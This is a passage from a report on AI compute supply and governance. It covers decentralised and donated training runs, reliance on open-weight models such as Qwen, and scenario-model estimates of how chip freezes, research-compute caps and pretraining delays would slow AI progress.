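Coordination limited the Pluralis-8B training run more than the supply of volunteers and their cards did. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and two-thirds of these never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis allowed about 60 volunteers at a time, since copies of the same layers drift apart when too many machines train them separately.

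### How far such runs can grow

The largest decentralised runs have used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same as at the frontier, so the gap would never close if both rates held. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the 20-fold rate largely reflects how small the earliest projects were.

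Epoch AI expects methods to allow much larger runs. INTELLECT-1 sent its changes as 8-bit numbers. By sending only a quarter of them, as 4-bit numbers, the same links could support a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs more text, so the run would take about 64 times as much compute. Epoch is less sure that anyone could gather the chips, and compares two existing networks:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would take about 49,000 RTX 4090s running day and night at 30% utilisation.
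- **Bitcoin's** mining network cost about $30 billion to build. The same amount spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that decentralised networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their current size, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin figure is the less realistic one because miners built that network with machines designed only for mining, while a decentralised AI project would have to buy the same chips as OpenAI.

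BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the blockchain network behind Covenant-72B was preparing a trillion-parameter model. With the method used for Covenant-72B, each participant would need about 14 times as much memory as before, or more than 100 B200s.

### Donated and public computers

Open projects can train larger models if someone gives them time on a proper cluster. In August 2026, Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and experiments as it goes, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used per token. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and three-quarters as much as DeepSeek's V3. Open Athena, which runs Marin, reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training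 run launched* (2026) that the foundation of Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and Lori Huang donated the chips.

Before the gift, Marin's largest runs had used about 10²³ FLOP, so one donor made a 25-fold increase possible. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, also reports that old hardware reduced the speedup from Marin's new training method. The method should have been 6.7 times as fast as the previous one, but it was only 3.6 times as fast on Google's older TPU v4 chips.

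Governments can supply computers for training, as donors do. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. Projects that use donated or public computers avoid the rental market, but they depend on a donor or public agency that can still get chips.

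### Dependence on released models

Most open projects never train a large model from scratch. Hugging Face reported that by October 2025, developers had published over 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

Scientists use open-weight models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22%, Meta's Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3%. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 62% included Qwen. The shares for Llama and the French family Mistral both fell between 2025 and 2026.

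Much of this dependence on Chinese models is within China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no apparent link to China, after adjusting for differences such as research field. The papers with no apparent link used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Chinese researchers would therefore be affected most if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen, and they can't officially use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models instead.

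Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, so projects could keep working with ageing models if new releases stopped. They could also switch to another developer's models, as many researchers seem to have done when they moved from Llama to Qwen. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the immediate loss would be about three months on the general tests, though it could grow if the remaining developers faced less competition.

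If American developers stopped as well, open projects would find it very hard to replace the missing models. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro required about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the 1,000 gaming cards more than six years. Marin's run is the best evidence of what an independent project can do, and it used less compute than DeepSeek had used two years earlier. Better methods make up for part of that difference.

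A chip limit that slows large developers does less damage to small projects than one that stops them, because it mostly delays the models that small projects adapt. Hugging Face argues that chip shortages have even helped open projects by giving Chinese laboratories a reason to share efficient methods and models. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the sharing followed the shortages, and Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish.

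### Do small projects escape chip limits?

People who think consumer and scattered hardware weakens chip export controls can point out that, outside a few countries, anyone can buy a gaming card, and that hundreds of millions of people have a computer regulators can't monitor. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits what governments can regulate, at least where enforcement relies on models being trained in large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly notes that data centres are attractive to regulators because they are few and easy to detect.

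The opposing view is that small projects depend on large ones for nearly everything. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most countries can't train advanced models, so released weights are one of their few routes to AI they can control. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offered GPUs. Gomes works for a regional government in Brazil, and exports of advanced chips to Brazil have needed an American licence since November 2026.

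The evidence favours the first view for fine-tuning and small training runs. Fine-tuning rarely needs new chips, and Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. The second view is much more accurate for models trained from scratch at the scale of V3. No group has trained such a model on gaming cards, and the projects that come near that scale use data-centre chips that someone else paid for.

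A worldwide production limit would hurt small projects more than export controls do, because the largest developers could outbid them for chips. Nvidia also earns far more from AI chips than from gaming cards, so if factory capacity and memory were scarce, it would probably make fewer gaming cards.

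## Scenario models of a freeze or cap on chip supply

No government has stopped AI chip production, so forecasters can study a halt only by changing the inputs to a model of AI progress. The result depends heavily on what the halt would stop and what it would allow to continue, and proposals for a halt differ on this.

### What would stop

Some campaigners want a hardware moratorium, which would end the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. They focus on chips because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data centre. They also argue that open-weight models soon match the best closed ones, so rules for a few leading laboratories achieve little. Existing chips could still serve users and train new models, and research on algorithms would continue.

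*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, outlines a stricter plan. Factories would stop making AI chips but could still make chips for phones. Inspectors would check that existing AI chips only run models of limited ability, such as ChatGPT, and aren't used to help develop new models. Governments would also restrict research on better algorithms. The plan relies on large data centres being hard to hide. For example, a secret site running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day. The companion presents the plan as a first draft by people who aren't experts in international law.

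A moratorium on building data centres would leave chip factories running. Operators could still replace old chips in their existing buildings with more efficient ones. If only one country stopped building, new chips could also go to data centres elsewhere.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that can simulate a freeze. In simplified form, it works as a loop:

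1. Researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments produce research effort.
2. Research effort improves algorithms.
3. Better algorithms, multiplied by training compute, give "effective compute", which determines how capable AI is.
4. More capable AI does more of the coding, which adds to research effort.

The main milestone is the automated coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

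In early 2026, one of the model's developers simulated a complete halt in the growth of both experiment compute and training compute, using the settings preferred by the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. The dates for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, are based on the model's estimate of the time between the two milestones.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
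|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 2031 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 2035 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | mid-2040s or later |

A freeze at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while one at the start of 2029 delays it by only one year. The 2029 freeze still delays superintelligence by about four years because it slows progress after the automated coder arrives.

The timing of a freeze matters so much because laboratories stop getting new compute but keep what they already have. The developer put growth in experiment compute at about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030. A laboratory frozen in 2029 would therefore have roughly six to nine times as much experiment compute as one frozen in 2027. It would also be only about 14 months from the automated coder, so it would already have made most of the necessary progress.

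These runs freeze a laboratory's compute, which is stricter than halting chip production because the largest developers could still outbid others for existing chips after a halt. If OpenAI raised its share of the world's running chips from 10–15% to half, its compute would grow about fourfold, equal to 15 months of growth at the threefold annual rate. The model therefore probably overstates how much a production halt alone would delay the leading laboratory.

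### Where the slowdown comes from

The developer also worked through a simpler version by hand. It assumes that ten times as much experiment compute gives 2.5 times as much research effort, so

*yearly gain in effort from compute = 2.5^(log₁₀ of yearly compute growth)*

If compute grows two- to threefold a year, effort grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55. Extra people help less. The developer assumed that a hundred times as much labour would only triple research effort, so a workforce growing 1.5- to twofold a year adds a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. With middle values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in effort:

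*log 1.4 ÷ (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 0.7*

Without new compute, research effort therefore grows at only 30% of its former rate. Algorithmic progress doesn't slow that much at once, because researchers still have the compute they had before the freeze. The slowdown grows as they go without the new compute they would have received. The developer estimated from a rough graph that algorithms would improve at about half their normal rate on average over the first 12 years.

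A freeze also stops training compute from growing. If growth in compute had supplied half of all progress and better algorithms the other half, a freeze would eliminate compute's contribution and halve that of algorithms, leaving progress at a quarter of its original pace. This matches the full model's result for a freeze in 2027, where reaching the automated coder takes about twelve years instead of three.

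The next table changes only the 2.5 and keeps the other middle values. The last column gives the pace that AI progress eventually falls to, again assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of that progress.

| Effort gained from ten times the compute | Compute's share of growth in effort | Eventual pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 52% | 24% of normal |
| 2.5 times | 71% | 15% of normal |
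| 5 times | 81% | 10% of normal |

All three values imply a large slowdown, because the freeze ends growth in training compute whatever happens to research. The size of the slowdown is more sensitive to how fast labour grows. If AI agents increased the supply of coding labour tenfold a year, compute's share of growth in research effort would fall to about 38%. That couldn't last, because in the full model extra coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold, and the agents also need chips to run on.

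### AI progress has overtaken the dates

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. A much larger change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of this, even with their most aggressive settings.

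All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder. A company that reached it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

If the new forecast is right, the estimate of a nine-year delay no longer holds. A freeze at the start of 2027 would come a year or less before the milestone, as the 2029 freeze did in the original run, and might delay it by about a year. It could still slow what happens after the milestone.

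The new dates are sensitive to one assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the forecasters' model to separate two kinds of research judgement: predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, and judging whether the thing measured reflects real value. The second is harder to teach an AI because nobody can easily check the answer. In this model, AI becomes better than top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 if it improves equally fast at both, but in February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast. A freeze in early 2027 would have much longer to take effect if the later date is right.

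### Which assumptions have outside support

The fourfold slowdown holds if the scenario model's assumptions are right, but some of those assumptions have much better support than others.

The model's best-supported assumption is that compute grows threefold a year. OpenAI's projected research spending for 2025, adjusted for the falling price of computing, implies slightly slower growth of about 2.4-fold in a year.

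The model's even split of progress between training compute and algorithms is plausible but uncertain. Compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms have improved three- to tenfold a year, compute has supplied 41% to 59% of progress. If they have improved only 1.6-fold a year, as Patel and Han estimate, compute has supplied 77%, and a freeze would slow progress more than the model predicts.

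The value of 2.5 for experiment compute comes from interviews and surveys, so it is mostly expert opinion. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether researchers can replace compute. Barnett's catalogue suggests that many published methods needed little compute, but laboratories spend billions on experiments, which they presumably wouldn't do if small ones were enough.

The threshold for the automated coder has the weakest support. The model originally based it on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

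The comparison between an early and a late freeze is more reliable than any of the dates because it depends only on compute growing quickly and the milestone getting closer each year.

### A delay at one laboratory

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

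The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and its chip supply keeps growing. When pre-training starts in January, the company can use any methods it has developed since, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things, since a six-week delay to a model can cost a company sales even if it barely changes when AI becomes dangerous.

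Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company continued this practice as AI took over its research, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This effect is far larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait recurs with every new model and slower research on one model delays the next.

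Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, since researchers could keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months. The two results agree well, but they aren't independent because both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

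A limit on research compute would have a larger effect, even if the chip supply kept growing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, and publish audited figures to prove it. They expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly as AI improves AI, and roughly estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay this acceleration by a year.

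A short calculation gives a similar answer. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. Cutting that share to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the original research compute. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to its old level after about 16 months.

A cap on research compute takes effect at once but weakens in absolute terms as new chips arrive. A freeze on chips has little effect at first, but its effect grows the longer it lasts. If AI is about to automate its own development, the cap has a larger effect in the critical year.

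### Better tools on the same chips

Critics of moratoriums point out that developers can make AI more useful without training a new model, for example by improving the software that lets a model use a computer, writing better instructions for each task, or checking the model's answers automatically. If a model succeeds half the time and a reliable checker can recognise success, a second independent attempt raises the success rate to 75% for at most twice the cost. Most such improvements are text files and short programs, which governments would find very hard to control.

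New tools for existing models are a good reason to expect AI to keep improving during a halt, but the gains are probably limited. One critic who makes this argument concedes that the tools might improve what a given model can do only two- or threefold. Testing new tools also takes compute, and running large teams of AI agents takes a lot of it. Some tools may not work well until models improve, which a halt would delay.

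### Whether progress would catch up

Another objection is that a limit only stores up progress (an "overhang"), which then arrives all at once when the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute causes a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and developers can then return to where they would have been without it.

AI Impacts compares two simple possibilities. Progress might follow an underlying curve, so that a laboratory released from a two-year limit soon makes up the two years. Or it might resume at the old rate, so that the laboratory stays two years behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two, and gives several reasons to doubt a full recovery:

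- A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer has already done one of 10²⁷ FLOP and learned from it.
- Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the next ones.
- Better models help with research, attract skilled staff and produce useful data.

The type of limit matters more than AI Impacts' two curves suggest. If governments capped the size of training runs for three years but let factories keep making chips, and the world's chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, developers would have about 18 times as many chips when the cap ended as when it began. A burst of progress would then be very plausible.

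No chips accumulate while production is halted. If a halt began in 2027 with a stock of 52 million H100e, as projected earlier, and factories later resumed at their 2026 rate, the stock would grow by about 60% in the first year after production resumed, which is slower than if the halt had never happened. Algorithms would keep improving during the halt, but developers could use the improvements immediately on their existing chips. Chip designs might also improve, so the first new chips could be much faster than the last old ones. Governments could reduce any burst of growth after the halt by raising production in steps.

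Some opponents of a pause expect no quick recovery and fear that AI progress would never regain its pace. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. This view is hard to reconcile with the fear of a sudden rebound after a halt.

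### A halt on one side

If only the United States and its allies stopped, China might overtake them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) respond in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which gives it room to slow down. Parrack also says this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies didn't, or if export controls broke down.

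Production estimates suggest that if the United States froze its chip stock at the start of 2027 and China refused to join the halt, China would not overtake it until about 2031 or 2032. This assumes that the United States keeps its present share until the freeze, which would give it about 37 million H100e. It also uses Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Huawei, in which the company produces 12 to 18 million H100e a year in 2030. A halt that also stopped sales of chipmaking tools and parts to China would delay this further.

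A halt of two or three years would therefore probably preserve the American lead in chips, though a lead in chips doesn't guarantee a lead in models. A much longer halt would need China's agreement. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so he favours pausing soon and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Whether existing chips are already enough

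The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the world may already have enough chips to build dangerous AI. If better algorithms eventually let a small cluster do what now takes a huge data centre, a halt would only delay such AI. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. By one rough estimate published with AI Impacts' article, GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but needs about eight to run.

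Supporters of a halt answer that discovering a method takes more compute than using it. Even if one data centre could run superintelligence with the right method, researchers might need many large experiments to find that method. The AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption, which is why an early freeze causes such a long delay in its scenarios.

But that reply is weaker at the end of 2026 than at the start. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, it will do so mainly on chips that factories have already made or will finish within months. A halt in production would then come too late to prevent that, though it could slow later progress.

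The plan in Yudkowsky and Soares's companion is meant to deal with this by restricting research and inspecting existing chips, as well as ending production. Its inspections depend on a leading model needing more than 100,000 chips to train. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that number would fall to about 3,700 within three years, and inspectors would have far more sites to find.
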